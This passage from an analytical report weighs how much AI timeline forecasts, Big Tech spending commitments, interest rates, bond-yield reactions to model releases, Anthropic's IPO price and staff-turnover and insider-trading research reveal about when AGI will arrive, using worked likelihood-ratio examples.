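| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came before any of these. His median fell from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, two years before he joined OpenAI, so inside information can't explain it. After he joined, it fell by only about two more years, to 2027, and he has since decided that 2027 was too early. Lifland, a superforecaster who followed the field from outside, began with a forecast 31 years later than Kokotajlo's. Their forecasts are now within a few years of each other, mostly because Lifland moved his earlier. This supports Kokotajlo's early judgement, but it doesn't show that access to a lab improves forecasts.

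Even these changes can reflect social influence as well as evidence about AI. Lifland thinks that one three-year shift in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. If social contact brings forecasters' views closer together, an outsider who treats each change as independent evidence will count the same opinion twice.

The direction of a change also matters, because a good forecaster's date should be about as likely to move earlier as later. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later through 2025, when coding progress was slower than they expected and they corrected their model, then earlier in 2026. They had helped write *AI 2027*, so the 2025 changes were somewhat embarrassing, which makes them more believable. Musk's date has only moved later, by roughly a year each year.

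In September 2026, Altman told TIME that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but now thought it might happen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra days later and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so his reasons to exaggerate had probably grown over that year. He was also describing his old view from memory. Marcus recalls that Altman had been making grand claims for GPT-5 thirteen months before, though someone could think a model was as good as someone with a PhD and still not expect superintelligence soon. Altman's remark is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders now expect faster progress. It would be stronger evidence if he had published a probability in 2025 and another in 2026 for the same milestone, and explained what he had seen in between.

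## What do spending commitments and market prices say about expected dates?

Spending commitments are harder to abandon than forecasts, because a company that has signed a 30-year lease on a data centre has to keep paying. At the end of October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years (reported in Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). Some people take totals like this as proof that the companies expect AGI soon. Others point out that a lab expecting AGI by 2027 should be buying far more computing power than any lab has bought.

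### What the companies have promised

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the five companies' capital expenditure from filings and earnings releases. The last column has newer plans from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast by June | 2026, as planned by October |
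|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | up to 145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | not given |

The June forecasts add up to $755 billion, or about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom. Some of the money goes abroad, and some pays for things like Amazon's warehouses.

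These figures are plans, which a company can cut next quarter. Bloomberg's $3 trillion is firmer because it consists of contracts. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same total, splits it into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes existing leases and debt.

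Leases have grown especially fast. At the end of 2025, the five companies had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to a Moody's count reported by Fortune (2026). By August the figure had reached $1.09 trillion, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

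Long contracts also spread large totals over many years. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for leases that have not begun, some of which run for 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion evenly over 30 years, the yearly cost would be about $13 billion, less than a tenth of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Many of the leases are probably shorter, which would make the yearly cost higher.

Announcements and options deserve much less weight. Wachter and Wachter made their own estimate of $1.1 trillion in capital expenditure for 2027 because no company had given formal guidance for that year. SpaceX's stock market filing set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year, but the company owes nothing if it misses that goal. An option to rent more space later lets a company delay its decision, so buying one requires little confidence.

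Even binding contracts are weak evidence of when a company expects AGI, because it would want data centres whether it expected AGI in 2028 or thirty years of steady growth in cloud computing.

### The market weight signal

Sarma and colleagues call the big technology companies' investment the "market weight signal". They argue that spending on this scale gives the companies "skin in the game", which sets the current boom apart from earlier waves of AI hype, none of which came close in size. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, while the big companies were already spending over $300 billion a year. (This compares one project with a whole industry, so it exaggerates the difference.)

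Besides the fear of falling behind a rival, they give two other reasons to discount the spending as a signal. The companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts too, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent. The companies also have few other investments that are large enough and equally attractive, so they might put the money into AI even without much conviction.

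Fear of a rival can justify heavy spending. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion would lose half its value if a competitor built AGI first, and $100 billion of extra data centres would prevent that. The data centres are worth buying if the chance of AGI is above 10%. An outsider who sees the company spend $100 billion can't tell whether it puts the chance at 15% or 90%.

Wachter and Wachter tried to work out what managers must believe to justify their spending on AI. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, and AI equipment lasts about four years, so the calculation starts with a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent about $2.45 trillion, which is enough to replace worn-out equipment and expand the stock to 2.7 times its old size. In their model, this expansion makes sense only if the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive, which would add about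 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030.

Their more dramatic scenarios add up to 58 points, but those also assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so it isn't evidence of what managers think. They calculate that Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would require the AI sector's output to grow a further 22-fold after 2027. The companies' spending doesn't require anyone to expect that much growth.

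The spending doesn't rule it out either. In the same model's equation for how much equipment a company should own, managers who saw no productivity gain so far, but a 7% chance each year of one on Amodei's scale, would want about the same amount of equipment. The spending therefore fits both a confident belief in a large, ordinary business and a belief in a small chance of an enormous productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter add that managers may be wrong, as in a bubble, or may each be investing as if they will win a race that only one can win.

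### Money that goes round in a circle

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Journalists can then report both a $10 billion investment and a $10 billion order, although no outside customer has paid anything. The chipmaker has risked only what the chips cost to make.

Nvidia has backed nearly one in three of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion, and the ones it backed account for about 60% of the group's combined value, according to PitchBook figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. The Bank was worried that trouble at one company could spread to others and threaten financial stability. Circular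 deals also make spending weaker evidence about AI timelines, because several large commitments can rest on one investor's opinion.

Labs' orders and their suppliers' spending overlap in a similar way. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large computing contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who counts both those labs' promises to buy computing power and Amazon's spending to supply it counts the labs' optimism twice.

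When a forecast that AGI will arrive soon helps a lab raise money, people may then cite the money as evidence for the forecast. But the money also buys chips, which help the lab build better models. Spending can therefore bring AGI closer even if the investors have no special knowledge. Many forecasters already include growth in computing power in their models, so they should adjust their dates only when spending differs from what they assumed.

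The spending is evidence of what the companies believe, and it justifies a small adjustment to a forecast. If spending on this scale were 90% likely with AGI three years away and 70% likely otherwise (both guesses), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, and a 20% forecast of AGI in three years would rise to about 24%.

### What a data centre has to earn

A simple calculation shows how much revenue the builders need. If a data centre's owner wants a yearly return *r* and the equipment lasts *n* years, then

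revenue needed per year = cost × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] ÷ margin

where the margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity run from about $10 billion to $40 billion. Take the highest, with Wachter and Wachter's 15% return and four-year life, and suppose the margin is 70%. The data centre then needs $20 billion a year, half of what it cost.

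If the equipment lasts six years, the requirement falls to $15 billion. Wiblin reports that customers still use many AI chips at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture, and that the rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% from December to July. Buildings and power lines last longer than the chips.

If this data centre earns $16 billion a year for six years without AGI, its owner makes slightly more than the 15% return. If AGI arrives in the third year and revenue quadruples, the owner makes far more. If demand stalls and revenue is only $8 billion a year, the income is worth about half of what the data centre cost. The owner therefore needs to be confident that demand won't stall, but doesn't need an opinion about AGI.

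The same applies to the whole industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. If they spent that much every year, they would eventually have four years' worth of data centres in use. Each year's worth would need to bring in half its cost in revenue annually, so the companies would need about $1.5 trillion a year in total. Wiblin's own estimate was lower, at about $600 billion of yearly revenue for $600 billion of capital expenditure.

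Dwarkesh Patel estimates that all human wages total roughly $50 trillion a year, so $1.5 trillion is about 3% of that. AI could earn that much while falling far short of doing most valuable work. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $117 billion a year in late 2026, which would reach $1.5 trillion in a little under four years if it doubled every year. That is a lot of growth, and OpenAI's growth had recently stalled. But Wiblin also thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends last another couple of years.

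The builders are taking a real risk, because Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle started doing so before they did and expects to stop by 2028.

### Why doesn't a lab that expects AGI buy more?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Amodei said he had a "hunch" that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run it, and asked why Anthropic wasn't trying to buy that much.

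Amodei answered that a lab has to order data centres a year or two before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said the same would happen if he were "just off by a year in that rate of growth", or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

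Amodei also gave a simplified model of a lab's business that we can use to calculate the risk. The lab uses half of its computing power for training and half for customers, and each $50 billion spent on serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue. So $100 billion of computing power supports at most $150 billion of revenue. The table shows the lab's yearly profit or loss at the end of 2027 for two sizes of purchase.

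| Computing power bought per year | Tenfold growth ($1 trillion of demand) | Fivefold growth ($250 billion) | Tenfold growth, a year late ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $670 billion | $330 billion profit | $420 billion loss | $570 billion loss |
| $300 billion | $150 billion profit | $50 billion loss | $200 billion loss |

The larger purchase is more profitable on average only if the lab is more than about two-thirds sure of tenfold growth. A lab that was 80% sure would gain on average by buying more, but if the alternative was fivefold growth, it would have a one-in-five chance of losing $420 billion, over three times the money Anthropic reported having on hand later in the year. A sensible manager might well refuse that risk, so a modest purchase doesn't show that the lab doubts its own forecast.

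Spending commitments also depend on forecasts of sales rather than of AGI. Amodei expected a delay between building what he calls a "country of geniuses" and earning trillions from it, because even a cure for a disease has to go through trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. A lab could therefore be right about when AGI arrives and still go bankrupt before its sales grew enough.

Patel objected that a lab could use the geniuses for its own research, and that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions before 2030. He thought extra spending on training brought diminishing returns, and said nobody could make $10 trillion of computing power by mid-2027. The industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year, and if this roughly tripled every year, it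 would be spending trillions by 2028 or 2029.

Amodei has the stronger argument, though Patel is right that no one could have inferred from Anthropic's purchases alone that its chief executive expected AGI within two years. Anthropic also turned out to be too cautious. Steady tenfold growth would have brought its revenue to about $42 billion a year by mid-August, but its third-quarter sales were equivalent to $67 billion a year. The company has since raised its computing commitments to about $800 billion over several years. A forecaster who had treated its early purchases as a measure of its expectations would have guessed too low.

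### What interest rates should do if AGI is near

Companies' purchases depend on their own finances, but government bond prices reflect the views of many investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of the formula is

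*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience and includes the risk of dying, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

When Chow and two fellow economists first made the argument on a forum, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or financial markets were badly wrong.

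Real rates are far below 31%. The 30-year yield on US inflation-protected bonds was about 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. But 31% is the rate if everyone is certain that growth will be 30%, and rates are much less sensitive to a moderate chance of AGI. Suppose that AGI either arrives in ten years and raises growth to 30% from then on, or doesn't arrive within 30 years. With the same values of *ρ* and *σ*, the version of the formula that allows for uncertainty gives these yields on a 30-year bond.

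| Chance of AGI in ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 7.6% |

The yield rises slowly as investors come to think AGI is more likely, because they buy the bond mainly for the future in which they will still need the money. If AGI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, the repayment hardly matters, so a 20% chance of AGI lowers the bond's value today by only about 20%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield by less than one percentage point. Inflation-protected yields can move that much for other reasons, such as government borrowing. A yield of 2.7% is therefore good evidence that most investors don't think AGI on this scale is very likely within ten years, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether they put the chance at 2% or 20%.

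Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from their own model. In it, AI booms raise expected long-term growth to about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people also save more when the future is uncertain.

The formula may also fail for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gives people more of what they already buy, extra money soon matters less to them. But if growth keeps bringing new goods worth having, Chow and colleagues accept that people may still want to save and rates need not rise. Rates also need not rise if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception applies if people expect extinction instead of growth.

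*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds that people may race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which changes the relation between interest rates and the returns on productive investment. Its model still predicts higher interest rates well before any breakthrough.

Lenders' willingness to make very long loans can also be misleading evidence about AI timelines. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, and an investment chief told Fortune (2026) that investors were comfortable with debt that long. The lenders evidently weren't expecting 30% growth or extinction. But a company that expected AGI to raise interest rates sharply would want to borrow at a fixed rate for a century, so it could sell such a bond even if its lenders didn't expect AGI.

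### What bond yields did when labs released new models

If interest rates depend on expectations about AI, they should move when investors learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bond yields around major model releases. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, although the theory predicts that good news about AI will raise them.

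The paper's first version covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or see less danger of catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) accordingly answered the title's question with "No". The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It now concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

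The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls this large were unlikely to be chance, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on either side, the result was no longer statistically significant after that correction.

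They also split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell clearly only around the first group. This is the best evidence that bond investors were reacting to AI rather than other news, although dropping two or three well-chosen releases can make the result statistically insignificant. Share prices, including Nvidia's, showed no clear response.

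The direction of the effect is still puzzling. In the simple model, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If those effects lasted and added up over 30 releases, improvements in AI would have led investors to cut their annual growth forecasts by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe.

One alternative explanation for the fall in yields is that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* points out that faster growth raises tax revenue a lot but public spending only a little, so US government debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. It calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and could cut yields by about 0.7 points, several times the fall that followed releases. Other economists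 suggest that AI profits go to wealthy people who save a lot, which also pushes yields down.

Another complication is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is.

If these explanations are right, bond investors could still be paying attention to AI, but the original argument from low rates is weaker. If good news about AI can push yields down through public finances and up through expected growth, a low yield might mean that investors expect little from AI or that the two effects cancel out. Yields would be more useful as evidence if economists agreed in advance which way such news should move them.

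### Share sales and Anthropic's flotation

Sceptics sometimes ask why lab employees sell shares if they think AGI will make their company enormously valuable. The usual answer is that almost all their wealth is in one company. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and $500,000 in other savings, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the shares will triple and a 20% chance that they will lose 90% of their value. The expected value of the shares is about 2.4 times their current value. An employee who followed a standard rule for investing under risk, maximising the average logarithm of wealth, would still sell about 17% of them.

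If the employee thought the chance of tripling was only 60%, following the rule would mean selling about half. The proportion that people sell can therefore be some evidence of their confidence, but outsiders usually see only a company-wide total and don't know who was allowed to sell, what else they own or whether they were buying a house. Beliefs about AGI can also lead people either to keep their shares or to sell them, since someone who expects AGI to kill everyone has a good reason to sell now.

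Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself and needed money to pay for computing power, so the sale was sensible whether its leaders expect AGI in two years or twenty.

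The price is more informative than the decision to sell. For investors to earn 10% a year, Anthropic has to be worth about $4.5 trillion in ten years. If it is then valued at 25 times yearly profit, and profit is 30% of revenue, it would need yearly revenue of about $600 billion. That is nine times its late-2026 revenue, or growth of 25% a year, which would be very good for a large company but wouldn't require AGI. Investors who fully believed Amodei's forecast of trillions in AI revenue before 2030 would probably have paid more, unless they expected competitors to take most of it.

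Share prices are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) lists them among the signs of approaching AGI to watch, but warns that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. Chow and colleagues think it is unclear even whether the prospect of AGI would raise or lower share prices, since AGI could bring huge profits or a catastrophe, and higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the flotation, and by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported. Few investors can have changed their expected date for AGI enough in a fortnight to explain such moves.

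## How well do turnover, job advertisements and insider share dealing predict results in other companies?

Nobody can yet check whether departures or hiring predict the date of AGI, but researchers can check whether they predict results in ordinary companies, using the quarterly profits and daily share prices of thousands of listed companies. Several large studies have compared what employees and executives did with how their companies performed afterwards. Most of the signs they tested predict results, but only slightly.

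### Staff turnover

American companies don't have to publish their turnover, so *Employee turnover and firm performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) estimated it from employees' online profiles. When more people left a company, its sales growth and return on assets (profit divided by the value of what it owns) tended to be lower in the next quarter. The link was stronger in small companies, young companies and those trying to replace the people who had left. It disappeared where turnover was very low, which suggests that a company can benefit from losing a few people.

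An earlier version of the study covered 3,612 companies. Klement's *Employee turnover is costly* reports that, in this version, one extra percentage point of turnover went with a 1.1% fall in return on assets. This presumably means 1.1% of the return itself, so a quarterly return of 2% would fall to about 1.98%. A fall of 1.1 percentage points would remove more than half of that return, which seems far too much.

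Older research also found a small effect. Julie Hancock and four colleagues pooled 157 results from 48 samples in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*. According to *CFO* magazine, the correlation between turnover and profit was −0.03, so differences in turnover explained about 0.1% of the differences in profit. Turnover was more closely related to customer service (−0.10) and to quality and safety (−0.12), which employees control more directly.

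The correlation with profit can be turned into a likelihood ratio. If turnover and profit both follow bell curves and have a correlation of size *r*, then

chance that a company with above-average turnover has below-average profit = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

When *r* is 0.03, the chance is 51%, compared with 50% for a company picked at random. The likelihood ratio is 51 ÷ 49, or about 1.04. Even a turnover rate two standard deviations above average would have a ratio of only about 1.10.

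Departures can also cause further departures. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies and found evidence of this. Possible explanations are that people who see a colleague find a better job realise they could too, and that those who stay may have to take on the colleague's work. The second and third exits from a team are then weaker evidence than the first.

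### Do senior and technical departures predict more?

Managers' departures seem to predict company results slightly better than staff turnover overall. Hammond, in *Using employee turnover data to forecast share price movements*, gives the pooled correlation for managers as −0.08, nearly three times the overall figure. Using the managers' figure raises the likelihood ratio from 1.04 to 1.11.

Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, tested which employees' job moves predict share prices. They collected the LinkedIn histories of about 1.03 million people who had worked for companies in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US-listed companies. For each month from 1985 to 2016, they calculated each company's net outflow, which is leavers minus joiners as a share of its staff.

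They then tested a strategy of buying shares each month in the 25% of companies with the lowest net outflow of staff and betting against the 25% with the highest. Adjusted for standard investment risks, the strategy earned 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year. The gains disappeared after three months but did not reverse, so investors were probably learning something the staff already knew.

The movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns, while those of finance staff, office administrators and consultants did not. Net outflows were followed by higher operating costs but not by lower sales. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that engineers, for example, see production setbacks before investors do. This supports the idea that a researcher's exit from an AI lab deserves more attention than a recruiter's.

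They also asked former employees why they had left. The 169 who replied rated the importance of their employer's prospects at an average of 4.39 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.62 for personal circumstances. But only about one in six of the people contacted for the survey responded, and some may have remembered their decision as shrewder than it was.

The LinkedIn sample was small, with about four departures and five arrivals per company in an average month. The link between turnover and results was stronger where the sample covered more of a company's staff, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one. But the data end in 2016. Several firms now sell turnover data to investors, who may have learned to use it, so the effect may be smaller today.

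Evidence about more senior people comes from departures of independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that after a director left unexpectedly, companies had poorer results and share returns, and were more likely to correct their accounts or be sued by shareholders.

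The departures might have caused these problems by weakening the board. To test this, the researchers used cases where a director had died, because a death also weakens the board but is unrelated to the company's prospects. The results better supported the explanation that directors had resigned because they saw trouble coming. Much of that trouble concerned how the company was run, as it did when OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024.

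Talented employees also tend to leave failing companies early. *Talent in distressed firms* summarises research by Baghai, Silva and colleagues on Swedish companies that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011. As a company approached financial distress, its most able workers were 50% more likely to leave than its average worker. This figure compares two groups of workers inside failing companies, so it is not a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A forecaster needs to compare departures from failing companies with departures from healthy ones, where able workers may also leave more often than average workers because they get more job offers.

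### Job advertisements

An increase in job advertisements is usually good news about a company. Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, found that companies which advertised more jobs tended to perform better afterwards, and that investors reacted positively to the increase. The advertisements came from the websites of more than 14,000 companies, according to IR Magazine's *Do investors look at job postings?*. LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data* quotes the paper's finding that an increase in postings went with faster growth in staff, overheads, sales and earnings over the following year. (LinkUp supplied the data and sells it to investors.)

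*Identifying overvalued stocks with corporate job postings* (Lev and Wu, 2022) found that the rate at which a company posted jobs predicted growth in its sales and gross profit for at least three years.

These results are consistent with companies hiring when they expect more business. The growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements is therefore reasonable evidence that their managers expected higher sales. Because the studies measured sales and profits, they can't confirm or refute sceptics' view that the same hiring is a sign that AGI is far off. A company could expect rapid growth from AI whether or not it thought AI would soon replace its salespeople.

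Gutierrez and colleagues also found that job advertisements were a stronger predictor of results when a company was probably expanding rather than replacing people. Zeki Data's counts imply that nearly all of Anthropic's research and engineering hiring in 2025 was expansion, while about half of Google DeepMind's recruits in the third quarter of 2026 replaced people who had left. The same number of advertisements would therefore be a weaker sign of growth at DeepMind than at Anthropic.

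### Why buying shares reveals more than selling them

In the US, senior managers, directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed company must report their trades in its shares. Lakonishok and Lee, in *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001), analysed just over a million of these trades from 1975 to 1995. Each year they ranked companies by how far managers' purchases outnumbered their sales over the previous six months. Over the next year, shares in the tenth of companies with the most buying returned nearly 8 percentage points more than shares in the tenth with the most selling. Adjusting for company size and for share price relative to the company's assets reduced the difference to 4.8 points.

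Most of this difference came from the purchases. Companies where managers bought more often than they sold beat similar companies by 2.0 points. Those where managers mostly sold lagged similar companies by 0.1 points, and did no worse than companies where managers didn't trade at all.

Lakonishok and Lee explain that people sell shares for many reasons, such as spreading their savings across different investments, but buy them mainly because they expect to make money. Selling was also more common among managers in the study, who sold about $8.0 billion of shares a year and bought only $1.7 billion on the market or privately.

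Researchers have many private reasons for resigning, as insiders do for selling shares. That is a good reason to expect departures to be weak evidence, even when the people leaving know a lot.

Outsiders can improve on this by ignoring the routine cases. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski separated predictable trades, such as those of an executive who sells some shares every March, from all others. The predictable trades made up over half of the total and were no use for forecasting. A strategy based on the other trades, both purchases and sales, earned 0.82% a month after adjusting for risk. By analogy, a long-planned retirement from a lab should count for almost nothing. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was far from routine, although he said little about dates.

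Agrawal and colleagues found that departures predicted returns better than arrivals. The analogy with share dealing seems to imply the opposite, that joining a company, like buying its shares, should reveal more than leaving it. Arrivals probably predict less well because new recruits haven't seen the company from inside, whereas a manager who buys shares has. A closer match for a share purchase would be an experienced researcher turning down a much larger offer to stay, or keeping their shares when the company lets them sell, but outsiders rarely hear about either.

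Anthropic's managers have had to report their trades since the company went public in November 2026, so forecasters can now watch for purchases. These probably won't tell them much, because Anthropic is worth well over $1 trillion, and Lakonishok and Lee found that managers' purchases predicted returns mainly in small companies. Among the largest companies, those whose managers bought the most did no better than those whose managers sold the most.

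### How small the effects are

The share-price results can also be converted into likelihood ratios, given an assumption about how much individual shares vary. In the table, the difference between a company's return and that of similar companies is assumed to have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over a month and 40 over a year. These are rough guesses, and larger standard deviations would bring the ratios closer to 1.

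| Sign | Result it predicts | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average turnover, all staff | Below-average profit | 1.04 |
| Above-average turnover, managers | Below-average performance | 1.11 |
| Net outflow of staff among the highest quarter of companies | Shares lag over the next month | 1.03 |
| Same, in the three years after a stock market listing | Shares lag over the next month | up to 1.09 |
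| Managers buy shares more often than they sell | Shares do better than similar ones over the next year | 1.08 |
| Managers sell shares more often than they buy | Shares do worse than similar ones over the next year | 1.00 |

An investor can still make money from a ratio of 1.03 by betting on hundreds of companies at once. If the companies' returns were independent, Agrawal and colleagues' strategy, which bets on about 250 companies and against about 250 others, would make money in roughly two months out of three and 19 years out of 20. Someone forecasting AGI is predicting only one date, so the errors can't average out in the same way.

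The likelihood ratio of 1.2 used earlier for a senior researcher's departure was made up, and it looks high compared with these figures. But most of the studies measured general flows of staff or shares, and the research on directors suggests that a single unexpected exit by someone who knows a great deal could be stronger evidence.

### How often finance chiefs' forecasts come true

Executives' forecasts have a poor record even when they concern money. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013). The executives forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year and gave a range, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it and a one-in-ten chance that it would rise above it. The return should have landed within the range 80% of the time,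 but it did so for 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

This result is less certain than it looks from the number of forecasts. The forecasts covered only 40 overlapping one-year periods, in a decade that included the end of the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, and only 5% to 8% of the executives approached in a typical quarter replied. But the ranges were too narrow even in calm markets, containing the outcome 59% of the time in the least volatile quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

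Lab leaders know far more about AI than finance chiefs know about next year's stock market, so their forecasts may be more accurate. However, executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects, where they had inside knowledge. Ben-David and colleagues mention a theory that managers who take large risks out of overconfidence tend either to reach the top or to get fired. If that is right, the people running AI companies are probably more overconfident than most.

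Experience helps finance chiefs only a little in judging how uncertain their market forecasts are. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that they widened their forecast ranges after actual market returns landed outside them, but not by enough to be well calibrated.

Suppose a lab leader gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2031. If the leader were as overconfident as the finance chiefs, the true chance would be about 36%, and a well-calibrated 80% range would need to span eight or nine years, nearly three times as long. Most of the extra years would have to come after 2031, because few remain before 2028. The finance chiefs did better on ten-year forecasts than on one-year forecasts, so this correction may be too large for a distant forecast. The correction also applies only to the width of the range, and doesn't show that leaders'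 central guesses are too early.

### Why this says little about the date of AGI

All of these studies predict financial outcomes, usually over the next few months or year. A lab's profits can easily rise without AGI getting closer, or fall while it does. A lab could sell a lot of ordinary software while research stalled, or lose money while a competitor built AGI.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence the extra step loses. Suppose a senior researcher leaves in 50% of months if their lab is about to do well and 55% if it is about to do badly, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, similar to the one for managers. Suppose also that the lab has a 70% chance of doing well if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it is not. (These last two figures are guesses.) The probability of a departure is then

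if AGI is near: (0.7 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.55) = 0.515

if AGI is not near: (0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 0.525

The likelihood ratio for AGI is 0.98, so the departure lowers a 20% forecast to 19.7%. Gary Marcus also saw the 2024 exits from OpenAI as a reason to lower forecasts, but this change is too small to matter. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people leave because rapid progress alarms them, which would raise the forecast. Turnover at a supermarket chain or an oil company can't help estimate that effect.

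The employees in these studies also had an easier judgment to make than AI researchers forecasting timelines. An engineer can see that a product is late and will cost more than planned, and the accounts will show it within months. A researcher at an AI lab can likewise see whether the latest training run went well. But to estimate when AI will do most valuable work, the researcher has to guess how many problems remain and how long each will take to solve, when nobody has solved them before.

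Researchers could measure the ratios in the table because they had thousands of companies, some of which did well and some badly. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can count how often departures or hiring sprees came before it.

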